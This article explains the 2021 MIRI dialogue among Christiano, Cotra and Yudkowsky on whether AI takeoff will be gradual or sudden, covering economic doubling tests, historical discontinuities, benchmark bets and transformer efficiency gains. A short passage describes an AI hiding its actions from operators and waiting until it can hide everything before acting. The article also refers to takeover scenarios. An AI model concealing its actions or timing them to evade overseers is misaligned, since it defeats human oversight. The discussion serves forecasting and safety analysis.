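# "More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress": the December 2021 dialogue on gradual or sudden AI takeoff

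## The takeoff debate and the December 2021 conversation

In debates about artificial intelligence, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. Some people who expect a takeoff think it will be gradual, with weaker AI having large economic effects before the most powerful AI exists. Others think it will be sudden, and that decisive AI can arrive while the economy has changed little. Both sides are usually talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

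The argument is older than modern language models. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes a 2008 disagreement in which the economist Robin Hanson expected an AI revolution spread over decades and Eliezer Yudkowsky expected one lasting between a few hours and a few years. Paul Christiano later took up the gradual side. Alexander explains that the speed of takeoff affects what people should do now. In a gradual takeoff, people would see the change coming, and they could test AI systems slightly weaker than humans and involve governments before the danger peaked. In a sudden one, people would need to have safety methods ready in advance, without trial and error on similar systems.

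On 6 December 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a chat log called "More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress". The speakers looked for observations that would show in advance whether AI takeoff would be gradual or sudden.

### The speakers and the series

Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. By the time of the chats he was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded. He is still its executive director, according to his web page. In September 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI (Axios, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra worked in 2021 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where she had developed a method of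 forecasting AGI from comparisons with biology. She is now on the technical staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and is still there. MIRI describes him as a founding researcher of the alignment field (*Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Richard Ngo, who had just moved to OpenAI, also joined in. The series page *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* gives most of these affiliations.

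The December log is the fourth in a series of Discord chats. In the first, which MIRI dates to 14–15 September 2021, Yudkowsky typed his objections to Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" as he read it, and then the two argued live. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky talked on 20–21 September, followed by Shulman and Yudkowsky on 21–22 September. The log that MIRI published in December is from 22–24 September, so its forecasts were already more than two months old. *2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Bensinger as the editor of the series, but the editing was light, and MIRI calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Speakers guess at numbers and take them back, so a single line quoted from the log may not be the speaker's settled view.

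### The doubling test

It is hard to check whether a takeoff is "gradual", so in "Takeoff Speeds" Christiano proposed a test based on gross world product, the total yearly output of the world economy. Takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

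The word "completes" means that the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling starts. Without that word, every explosive takeoff would qualify, because any single year in which output doubled would also fall within a four-year period in which output doubled.

If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. To double in *T* years, it needs average yearly growth of 2^(1/*T*) − 1.

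| Time for world output to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 10 years | 7% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Alexander estimates that world output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano took 3% a year as the current growth rate in his essay. A gradual takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore needs four years of growth at more than six times today's pace. Even 7% a year, a threshold he and Yudkowsky later used in one of their forecasts, would be far above recent growth rates.

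Christiano measured takeoff by economic output because he thought it was a good indicator of other large effects, such as military advantage. He expected AI to be able to grow the economy by, say, 50% in a year before it could double the economy in a year, and he thought the gap would probably be years.

Yudkowsky thought this framing already missed his view. He did not expect growth to climb through any of these stages. In his main scenario it "stays at 5%/year" until AI kills everyone within seconds. He said he would gladly argue that no four-year doubling will come first, if an AI consuming the solar system counts as a year of doubled output. In a later comment setting out Yudkowsky's reasons, Bensinger stressed how many things the test requires at once: AI capable enough to double the economy, yet not capable enough to lead to superintelligence within four years; people who choose to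 build it and apply it widely; and regulators who let them.

### Christiano's argument

The gradual view depends partly on competition. When an ability is worth money, many people try to improve it, and they find the easy improvements early. Easy improvements that produce enormous gains are therefore rare, and become rarer as more people and money enter the field. Christiano's other main premise is that a worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and would have almost as large an impact. If both premises hold, somebody builds and profits from the worse version first, and the most powerful AI arrives in a world that earlier versions have already changed.

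He also made the argument in terms of investment. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum should have bought an AI that could "merely" transform it, so somebody should have made that investment and earned six months of extraordinary profits. Christiano expected the field to be huge by the time such systems are within reach. In September 2021 he put yearly research spending at around $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and he guessed that it would reach trillions of dollars.

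The same reasoning applies to AI that improves AI, which many people take to be the strongest reason to expect a sudden jump. Christiano agreed that it leads to runaway growth. But in a comment on the series, he estimated that human researchers alone double the efficiency of AI roughly once a year, and that the doubling time will be about six months when AI first does most of the work. He argued that it cannot be ten seconds at that point, because an AI improving itself that fast would earlier have been only as fast as the humans, and would have overtaken them then.

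He thought a sudden takeoff very likely, however, if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or cannot do so for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day change their minds. Alexander reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance overall.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky treated AGI as a single event with causes of its own. In the December log he called it "just a Thing That Happens" and denied that it has to be the climax of an economic story. On his view, whether some reachable algorithm yields general intelligence is a fact about computer science, and neither the sales figures of earlier software nor the record of ships or bridges settles it.

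Yudkowsky mainly disputed the premise that a nearly finished design has nearly the full effect. He granted that every invention has precursors, but argued that a system with 95% of the parts of a later one may have well under 10% of its impact. His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if the factor is 0.999, but if it is 1.001, only a fifth of a percent higher, the reaction is about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 rounds. An AI that can improve itself might cross a similar threshold, in which case the "mediocre" self-improver that Christiano expects could precede the great one by only a month or an hour.

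An AI's strategy could also produce a jump. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has reason to wait, since they would probably catch it if it acted. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason, so a small gain in ability can take it from doing nothing alarming to acting.

Finally, Yudkowsky argued that AGI need not be preceded by visible effects on the economy, though it could be. Laws, licensing and slow adoption keep many useful technologies from showing up in world output. Flawless machine translation might arrive years before AGI, he said, but most barriers to trade and migration would remain because they are not language barriers. An AI powerful enough to end the world would not need legal approval to act. His view allows for profitable predecessors to AGI but does not depend on them.

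The chain reaction shows that smooth inputs can produce sudden, violent outputs, so gradual engineering does not guarantee a gradual takeoff. It does not show that AI research is near such a threshold or that AI has one. Yudkowsky acknowledged this while reading the essay, describing his scenarios as possibilities nobody had ruled out. Christiano kept asking for a model of why an AI's contribution to research would go from almost nothing to overwhelming without spending time in between, and he did not feel he got one.

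The abstract debate rested on a more concrete disagreement about the AI of 2021. MIRI summarizes Christiano's view as being that the technology for AGI essentially already existed in systems such as OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and needed steady scaling with more computing power over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI. If Christiano was right, a weak early version of AGI was already on sale and observers could watch it improve, whereas if Yudkowsky was right, they could learn rather little about AGI from GPT-3's commercial progress.

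### Speed, continuity and date

People on both sides often conflate three questions: how long takeoff lasts, whether it includes a jump, and when it comes. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whose definitions AI Impacts lists alongside Christiano's test, classifies takeoffs only by duration. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff with a four-year doubling, which Christiano called "slow", would be moderate on that scale.

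The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuous" only for a switch to a new growth mode, visible as a sudden step in AI's abilities or in their rate of improvement. Growth can be extremely fast without such a step. In the first chat, Christiano sketched a case where AI doubles the speed of AI research, doubles it again six months later, and then again after three months. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year. This pattern, called hyperbolic growth, has no sudden step, though physical limits would eventually stop it.

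A small model shows how this affects the doubling test. Suppose AI can substitute for human work everywhere, so that world output is human output plus AI output. Human output grows 3% a year and AI output triples each year. Four years before AI output equals human output, it is little more than 1% of the total. Over those four years the economy grows by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53%, which more than doubles it, and in the fifth year it doubles again. This counts as a gradual takeoff under Christiano's test, although people living through it would be unlikely to call it gradual.

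If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the curve is just as smooth, but the economy's first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only about 12% as much as people do. Over the previous four years, the economy has grown by only about a quarter, so this path fails the test without any discontinuity. The test measures how steep the path is, so a failure would not by itself prove Yudkowsky right about hidden thresholds. People might also have little time to react even if the economy passed.

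Christiano had written that slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI then has large effects sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. The claim is true if one counts back from the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expect a gradual takeoff usually expect the large effects to come later, counting from 2021. The arrival date also affects the test. If the most powerful AI were only two or three years away and the economy were still growing normally, there would hardly be time for a full four-year doubling first, even if the engineering progressed smoothly. Christiano accepted a version of this. Asked about an upheaval in 2025, he said that if it were on the scale of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, his prediction would have been wrong because important assumptions behind it would have failed.

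### Two views that fit the same present

By the time of the December log, the speakers wanted a prediction they could check before the end of the world. They kept struggling to find one because Christiano and Yudkowsky each believed his own view described the present well, so neither felt any pressure to predict something odd about next year. If both assign an event the same probability, its occurrence can't favor either view. Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to make a bold forecast that no ordinary superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts) would make. Christiano saw nothing strange or narrow in his own outlook, so he had no such forecast to offer.

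Cotra reminded Yudkowsky that Christiano had offered to bet on almost anything, and Yudkowsky answered that a bet needs an actual disagreement. He imagined pointing out that AI systems were taking less and less time to get from human-level to superhuman performance at a task, and Christiano cheerfully agreeing to bet that the trend would continue. Yudkowsky would protest that the trend supported his own view, and that Christiano's theory ought to predict a constant interval. Christiano would reply that he was free to follow trends like any other forecaster, and they would have no disagreement to bet on.

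Christiano said he had offered to bet largely because he was frustrated at hearing that reality keeps surprising people like him. He was fine with the two of them agreeing about everything observable and differing only about AGI, but the situation was then symmetrical, and Yudkowsky could not also claim that experience had refuted the gradual view. Yudkowsky suggested starting from their different pictures of the final days, which clearly conflicted, and working backwards to earlier events that would fit one picture better than the other. The speakers called the two worlds the "Paulverse" and the "Eliezerverse".

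## Evidence from the history of technology

Christiano and Shulman based much of their confidence in a gradual takeoff on other technologies, most of which improved without sudden leaps. Bensinger asked what those technologies had to do with AI. He considered the possibility that researchers could find an algorithm, different from current methods, that reasons about science as well as a person does without needing enormous computing power. Like Yudkowsky, he thought that whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about computer science. He saw no reason why ships or bridges would have grown more suddenly in a world where it exists than in one where it doesn't.

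Bensinger himself suggested that one possible link is the world's tractability, or how easily people can understand and exploit its principles. A very tractable world would already have had many enormous breakthroughs, and AGI would have a larger effect there. Our history contains few such breakthroughs, so even if AGI depends on a single secret, finding that secret might change less than one would think. Ngo agreed, though less strongly than he thought Christiano did, and added that history also shows how competitive innovation is, which matters because Christiano's argument depends partly on competition.

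Shulman used the history of technology as evidence of how ideas are distributed. If progress usually depended on a few giant ideas, he argued, the record would be lumpy. Instead, the work of thousands or millions of people mostly averages out, including in past computer science. He still expected AI that improves AI hardware and software to cause wild acceleration. But he objected to assuming that a huge algorithmic leap, with no weaker predecessors, would happen at the same moment. He called that a "separate, additional miracle" and thought it deserved a large probability penalty.

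The timing is less of a coincidence if the leap starts the acceleration, as it could in Yudkowsky's scenario. But the leap would still have to come before ordinary progress started the acceleration, so it matters how rare such leaps are.

### The AI Impacts study

The research group AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped. The suggestions came from personal contacts, questions on social media, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs. The group then looked for measures with usable historical data. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers had no formal procedure for choosing cases and were deliberately looking for jumps.

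The researchers measured each jump in years of normal progress. For example, suppose a metric had been rising by 2 a year, then rose from 600 to 800 in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years. They called it "robust" if, in their judgment, it clearly broke with an established trend, since a surprising data point means little when the earlier data are sparse or erratic.

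AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends. These trends contain 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress at once, but only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events caused those 14.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
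| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
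| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Large jumps are rare, averaging about one per thousand years for each trend, according to Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). But each jump adds a lot of progress at once, and on average about 14% of all the progress in a trend came from large, robust jumps. This figure is closer to what Shulman and Yudkowsky disagreed about, because it estimates the chance that a technology crosses a particular threshold during a jump. At 14%, a leap to AGI would be unlikely, but a good deal more likely than the word "miracle" suggests.

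However, the researchers were looking for jumps, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The study also covers very little AI. Ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 show no jump of more than ten years. Image recognition shows no jump that large in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known contest by a wide margin, but the earlier trend was only two years long.

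Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps in each trend that tracked a product feature, such as ship size, and 0.7 in each of the other trends. This fits Christiano's expectation of smooth progress in a technology's overall usefulness, not in each of its features. For example, nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive energy per weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause explosions. Christiano considered a jump like the bomb's the outer limit of what was plausible for AI, and pointed out that the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending.

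In 15 of the trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, fast progress often continues after a jump.

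### Does the record carry over to AI?

Cotra said the study does not assume that AI resembles bridges, except that people try hard to improve both. It is about how often somebody finds an idea that greatly improves a technology that many others are already working on. She also said nobody was using the study to predict how powerful mature AI would be, since Christiano agreed that AI would eventually be extremely powerful.

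Bensinger still wondered how the record could show that the first AGI systems would have little impact. In a follow-up chat a few days later, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that if discoveries in many different fields rarely have an immediate impact, there is probably a common reason, even if nobody knows what it is, and one should expect it to apply to the next field too. If one technology in twenty had made such a jump, Shah would start at about 5% for a new one and then adjust for its details. Learning that a bomb used entirely new physics, for example, would raise his estimate. He knew of no comparable fact about AI, because he did not see why the human brain was a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network.

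Bensinger accepted the form of the argument but gave it little weight. Humans are a known case of general intelligence having an enormous effect, and he thought this far outweighed any average over technologies such as steam engines and telescopes. He compared relying on the average to standing in a bookstore and worrying that most stores do not sell books.

Shah's 5% was an illustration, not an estimate from the study. Still, his reasoning seems right as a starting point, and the dispute is about how far the details of AI should move people from it. That depends on whether AGI will be a larger version of the neural networks of 2021, which data about ships can't settle. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander puts the burden of proof on Yudkowsky. He compares progress to a thousand miles of gently sloping ground with perhaps three cliffs. He accepts that there could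 be a bigger cliff just out of sight, but would want specific evidence for it.

### The Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky objected to this approach using the example of the Wright Flyer, the airplane that the Wright brothers first flew near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in 1903, after earlier machines had failed to fly. He doubted that anyone could have predicted it by finding the industries that used its predecessors and studying their profits. Historians can fit the Flyer into a grand story about travel, but he thought people at the time would have had little luck using that story to predict it.

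Cotra replied with her account of Christiano's view, which is that new things usually first appear as poor prototypes and change the world only after a lot more investment. Aircraft, for example, transformed travel decades after the first flight. That flight caused a jump in a measure like height flown, which almost nobody was trying to improve, but did not affect measures that many people were trying to improve, such as cost per mile.

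Yudkowsky compared the Wright Flyer to the arrival of AGI, and all earlier AI to ships and trains. In Christiano's view, AI's equivalent of the first flight had already happened, perhaps with AlexNet, and the AI of 2021 was like aviation in the decades after Kitty Hawk.

The AI Impacts data allow a partial test, and the result depends on the measure. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years ahead of the trend, by a British jet that was 19 years ahead in 1956. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919 because it reflected sixteen years of gradual improvement in airplanes all at once. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only about six years ahead of the trend for ships if it could have crossed the ocean. It could not fly nearly that far, and by the time airplanes could, they were about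 four times as fast as the best liners.

This jump is some evidence against the claim that heavily contested measures improve smoothly. Shipping lines had competed for about eighty years to build faster liners, and the fastest held a title, the Blue Riband, but this didn't prevent a jump when airplanes overtook them. However, the jump followed sixteen years of worse airplanes, and people who tracked the speed and range of aircraft could have seen it coming. Two pilots also made the crossing in a modified bomber, not a cheap passenger service, so cost per mile may not have jumped.

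The telegraph shows how narrow a jump can be. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, which was far faster than sending it by ship and put the cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend for short messages. For messages of more than about 1,400 words, a ship would still have been faster, so the cable was no improvement.

This dependence on measures can also support Yudkowsky's side. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper about a benchmark, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. Progress is steady throughout, but that would be little help to anyone who didn't know which number to watch or what would happen at 200.

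### From GPT-1 to products

Cotra also named GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, as an example of a crude prototype. GPT-1 was a research model that few people outside the field noticed. OpenAI began selling access to its much larger successor GPT-3 in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies have since invested far more money in such models and now sell them widely. This fits Cotra's pattern well, although it took years rather than the decades that aviation took.

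The pattern is easier to see in hindsight, though. Cotra's list of prototypes also included DeepMind's programs for playing Atari games and the board game Go, which did not themselves grow into widely sold products. Someone writing in 2018 would have had to know which prototype to follow. As Bensinger pointed out, how poor a first version is also depends on the technology, and the first nuclear weapons were powerful enough to destroy cities.

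The history of GPT-1 favors Christiano because he expected it more firmly, but it does not refute Yudkowsky, who allowed for profitable AI before AGI. A takeoff from the same line of models, without any further large insight, would count heavily against Yudkowsky. If a takeoff came from some new method instead, language models might turn out to be like ocean liners, which aircraft replaced.

### Chimpanzees and humans

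Human evolution was the precedent that mattered most to Yudkowsky. He pictured Christiano and Shulman at the dawn of the hominids, studying how high various species fly to work out whether one would ever leave the atmosphere. Alexander reports that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, which changed little, and roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, which produced a species that took over the world.

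Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build up a culture, so simple changes could bring large gains in those abilities. AI companies want useful systems and look for such changes all the time. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before setting up a sales department. Sales then soar, but few real companies would have waited so long. Christiano persuaded him that the chimpanzee analogy deserves little weight.

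Christiano acknowledged that features nobody is optimizing can change very quickly. His reply is a good reason to expect gradual progress in what companies train and sell, but it is less reassuring about an ability that matters for takeoff and that nobody is trying to improve or measure.

Christiano thought humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having larger brains with more neurons. Yudkowsky asked why, then, elephants, whose brains are several times heavier than ours, had not become generally intelligent. He also argued that large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than hominids could, so hominids must have had better "algorithms" that made extra neurons worth having. Shulman replied that about 98% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, probably to control its trunk, and that the human cerebral cortex has about three times as many neurons as the elephant's.

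Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky's argument placed the important innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and primates, and that he seemed open to the idea that brain size explained much of the later difference between chimpanzees and humans. She asked why he was then so sure that AGI would appear suddenly and without much precedent, when it might come from slowly scaling up existing methods.

Yudkowsky answered that Cotra was confusing what a thing is made of with whether people can predict its effects from the history around it. The Wright Flyer did not need "an unprecedented new kind of steel that floats" to be the first airplane that flew. Similarly, AGI could be made of familiar parts and still be an event that people could not predict from the earlier history of AI.

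This is a fair defense of the claim that AGI could arrive suddenly, but it does not fully answer Cotra. On 21 September she had asked what would change if the difference between chimpanzees and humans were mostly brain size. Yudkowsky had said that this would be "a pretty different world" and would affect his views on takeoff. He associated predictable returns from adding more of the same with a kind of intelligence less dangerous by default. If size explains most of the difference, human evolution is still an example of steady growth in brain size with sudden consequences, but it gives little support to the idea that AGI depends on an undiscovered algorithm.

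## Evidence from measured progress in machine learning

Machine learning researchers measure their progress constantly, so the field offers a more direct test than ships or chimpanzees. By 2021 they had found scaling trends in language models, whose errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as the computation used to train them grows. Christiano expected performance to keep following such curves, while Yudkowsky expected new algorithms to occasionally push it above them.

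### The basket bet

Cotra suggested a bet in the December 2021 dialogue, which she, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed at some length. Somebody would choose N performance measures, and Yudkowsky would bet that the scaling trend would break upward in more than K of them within two or three years. Building bigger models would not be enough for him to win, because the models would have to do better than their size predicted.

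The idea of using a portfolio of benchmarks came from the chat of 21 September, in which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky had looked for a single benchmark to bet on. Yudkowsky said he could not have known in 2015 that Go would be the game to break its trend, so he would have needed a portfolio. A portfolio also makes a modest disagreement easier to see. Suppose Christiano gives each measure a 10% chance of breaking its trend upward and Yudkowsky gives it 25%. A break in one measure would favor Yudkowsky's view by only 2.5 to 1. With 20 independent measures, the chance of more than three breaks is about 13% on Christiano's numbers and 77% on Yudkowsky's. Real measures would not be independent, since one new algorithm could improve many of them together.

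Yudkowsky agreed in principle but hesitated, partly because he was nervous about what Christiano would count as a "break". He also expected most measured trends to continue, because people work to improve whatever they measure, even when the measure stops reflecting real ability. He thought people's own sense of a system's intelligence would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on. He still feared that both of them would consult the same data and claim the same trend.

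He said that trends within one fixed technology often break down, while trends in measures that people can game continue but lose their meaning. Across many technologies, he expected trends to break upward occasionally, when an algorithm as important as the transformer appears. A bet would therefore have had to specify whether new architectures counted. The speakers never agreed on that, or on N, K and the list of measures, so nobody can score the bet today.

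### What GPT-4 showed

Cotra thought they might also bet on GPT-4, which did not yet exist. She thought Yudkowsky was saying that people would not find it more coherent than GPT-3. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he had said only that he "would not be terribly surprised" if GPT-4's benchmark results followed the graph but it did not seem much smarter in conversation. He thought this split was more likely to appear somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than specifically with GPT-4. He cited computer chips as a precedent, saying that people had kept the graphs of Moore's law looking steady even though home computers sped up far less in the 2010s than in the 1990s.

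Shulman replied that people's impressions of language models had correlated well with benchmarks, and he expected that to continue. Because the scaling trend had held while its inputs grew by eight or nine orders of magnitude, he was confident that it would hold for the next couple, but not for ten more.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Shulman turned out to be right. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth. GPT-4 was clearly better on measures other than text prediction too. It scored in about the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5, an improved GPT-3, scored in about the bottom tenth,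 and people preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on roughly 70% of prompts.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and architecture secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scaling alone. Still, Yudkowsky had said that GPT-3 was noticeable evidence for Christiano's view, and that a disappointing GPT-4 would be stronger evidence against it. GPT-4 did not disappoint, so Christiano deserves some credit, but not a lot, since Yudkowsky also thought the trend would probably continue for one more step.

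### A fourfold gain from one idea

The speakers disagreed most sharply about how much a single invention can achieve. They measured this with a compute multiplier, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. Christiano said he would be surprised by a clever innovation that helped more than spending four times as much on compute, and more surprised as the field grew. Yudkowsky thought he would very likely win a bet on that, and he expected more gains as large as the transformer's.

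By an innovation, Christiano meant an idea that took little work to find compared with the work already done on the problem. If a hundred startups with $10 billion between them search for ideas and one $100 million startup finds a tenfold improvement, that counts. He would not be surprised if a team as large as all previous efforts combined made a giant improvement. He guessed that a new idea already gave one group less than a tenfold advantage over its rivals in machine translation, and would give less than a twofold advantage in the tasks that matter most to takeoff. But he admitted to knowing little about translation, and in the earlier chat he had accepted that for any important task there might be one innovation worth a tenfold increase in model size.

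Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have passed the fourfold threshold in 2017. Google researchers introduced this neural-network design that year, and it largely replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Christiano had just dismissed the switch as too small to count, and in the earlier chat he had estimated that well-maintained LSTMs were only about three times behind. But when he looked at the translation results in the original paper, he read them as a gain of about 100 times for English to German and 10 times for English to French.

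*Attention Is All You Need* estimates how much computation training took, in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. It scores translations with BLEU, which measures how closely they match human translations. Some of the earlier systems were ensembles, in which several separately trained models translate together.

| System | English–German: cost (BLEU) | English–French: cost (BLEU) |
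|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 2.0 × 10^19 (26.0) | 1.2 × 10^20 (40.6) |
| Best earlier ensemble | 7.7 × 10^19 (26.4) | 1.2 × 10^21 (41.3) |
| Transformer | 3.3 × 10^18 (27.3) | 2.3 × 10^19 (41.8) |
| Saving over the single model | 6 times | 5 times |
| Saving over the ensemble | 23 times | 52 times |

In all four comparisons, the transformers used less than a quarter of the compute. These savings understate the gain in one way, because the transformers also scored higher. The best earlier German ensemble had used eight times the compute of one of its members to gain 1.2 BLEU points. At that rate, it would have needed about five times more compute to match the transformer, which makes the multiplier about 120. Christiano did not explain his figure of 100, but he may have reasoned in a similar way. The same method gives nearly 190 for French, far above his figure of 10. But ensembles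 use compute inefficiently, so comparing against them overstates the transformer's advantage. The table supports a gain of at least five or six times, and probably a good deal more.

Christiano conceded that this was evidence against his view and that the size of the gain surprised him. He thought DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold was also evidence against it, perhaps with an even bigger gain, although he was unsure how many people had worked on the methods it beat. But he kept his forecast, saying that if teams of 10 to 20 people were still finding hundredfold gains as transformative AI approached, the world would be very different from the one he expected.

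To find out what would count as evidence against Christiano's view, Yudkowsky imagined DeepMind releasing a translation system in 2023 that was about as good as a human and matched the previous best with a twelfth of the training compute. He added complications, such as a baseline that was already a year old. Christiano asked how good Google's translation was by then, and whether the new product served a market that was large compared with its development cost. He said that translation good enough for live text chat with a contractor in Indonesia would almost certainly qualify. He agreed that a tenfold win by DeepMind over Google Brain within a year would be significant evidence against his view.

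By 2023 people were indeed getting good translations from AI, but the system was GPT-4, a general model that used far more compute than dedicated translation systems. Yudkowsky had also predicted that companies would not publish the data needed to compare expensive models, and he was right about GPT-4.

### EfficientZero and crowded fields

A possible test case, a program called EfficientZero, appeared within weeks. It learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, and scored 2.7 to 2.8 times as high as the previous best on that task. In a later chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky suggested that this result, if true, straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view. He thought the higher scores meant little by themselves and asked how many more frames the old method would need to match them. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that the most efficient version of MuZero,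 the DeepMind program on which EfficientZero builds, would need about four times as many.

Christiano suspected that the true figure was above four but didn't find it very surprising. He guessed that the benchmark had improved about fourfold and twofold in the two previous years, so another fourfold gain was not far off the trend. A small academic group's program, not MuZero, had held the record on this task, and EfficientZero combined that program's better predictions with MuZero's method of searching ahead. If DeepMind had already worked hard on the problem, he would have given a similar new project only a 10–20% chance of big progress.

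EfficientZero was a poor test of the fourfold threshold because it saved frames of play, not compute. Christiano thought its method of combining techniques used more compute to save those frames.

Yudkowsky argued that if Christiano's view allows a large jump on a problem because few people had worked on it, AGI might also come from an area that few people had worked on. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He expected any line of research close to transformative AI to attract much more work than language models did in 2021, and at least a thousand times more than learning Atari games quickly did. He had estimated that DeepMind's Go programs ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and he explained that jump too by how few people had been trying to improve Go programs.

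Whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its borders. Before 1903, many inventors worked on flight but few worked on powered airplanes. If a small team built AGI with some new technique, a defender of the gradual view could say afterwards that few people had been working on that technique, even though many were working on AI. Christiano can best avoid this by naming the task in advance and counting everyone who is trying to do it by any method, along with the money at stake. He asked for such numbers in the chat. They make his view testable for translation or programming, but are less useful for an ability that nobody has yet recognized as a separate task.

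### A few large gains or many small ones

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which inventions had reduced the compute needed to train language models. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated from published models that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. With all of them, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, but multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7.

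Then they trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew. At a more demanding level of performance, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute. Extending the curves gives a gap of about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. At 2023 levels they reconstruct a total gain of 3,360 times, which is the product of three parts:

| Source of the gain | Compute multiplier | Share of the total, on a log scale |
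|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other improvements they included | 2.6 | 12% |

The multiplier can grow because the two designs improve at different rates as compute increases. If the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *C*^(−α) with compute *C* for the old design and as *C*^(−β) for the new one, the multiplier is proportional to *C*^(β/α − 1). When β is larger than α, the multiplier grows as compute budgets rise, so a single idea from 2017 can look like years of steady progress. In an example by Gundlach and colleagues, the same series of models gains about 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary transformers.

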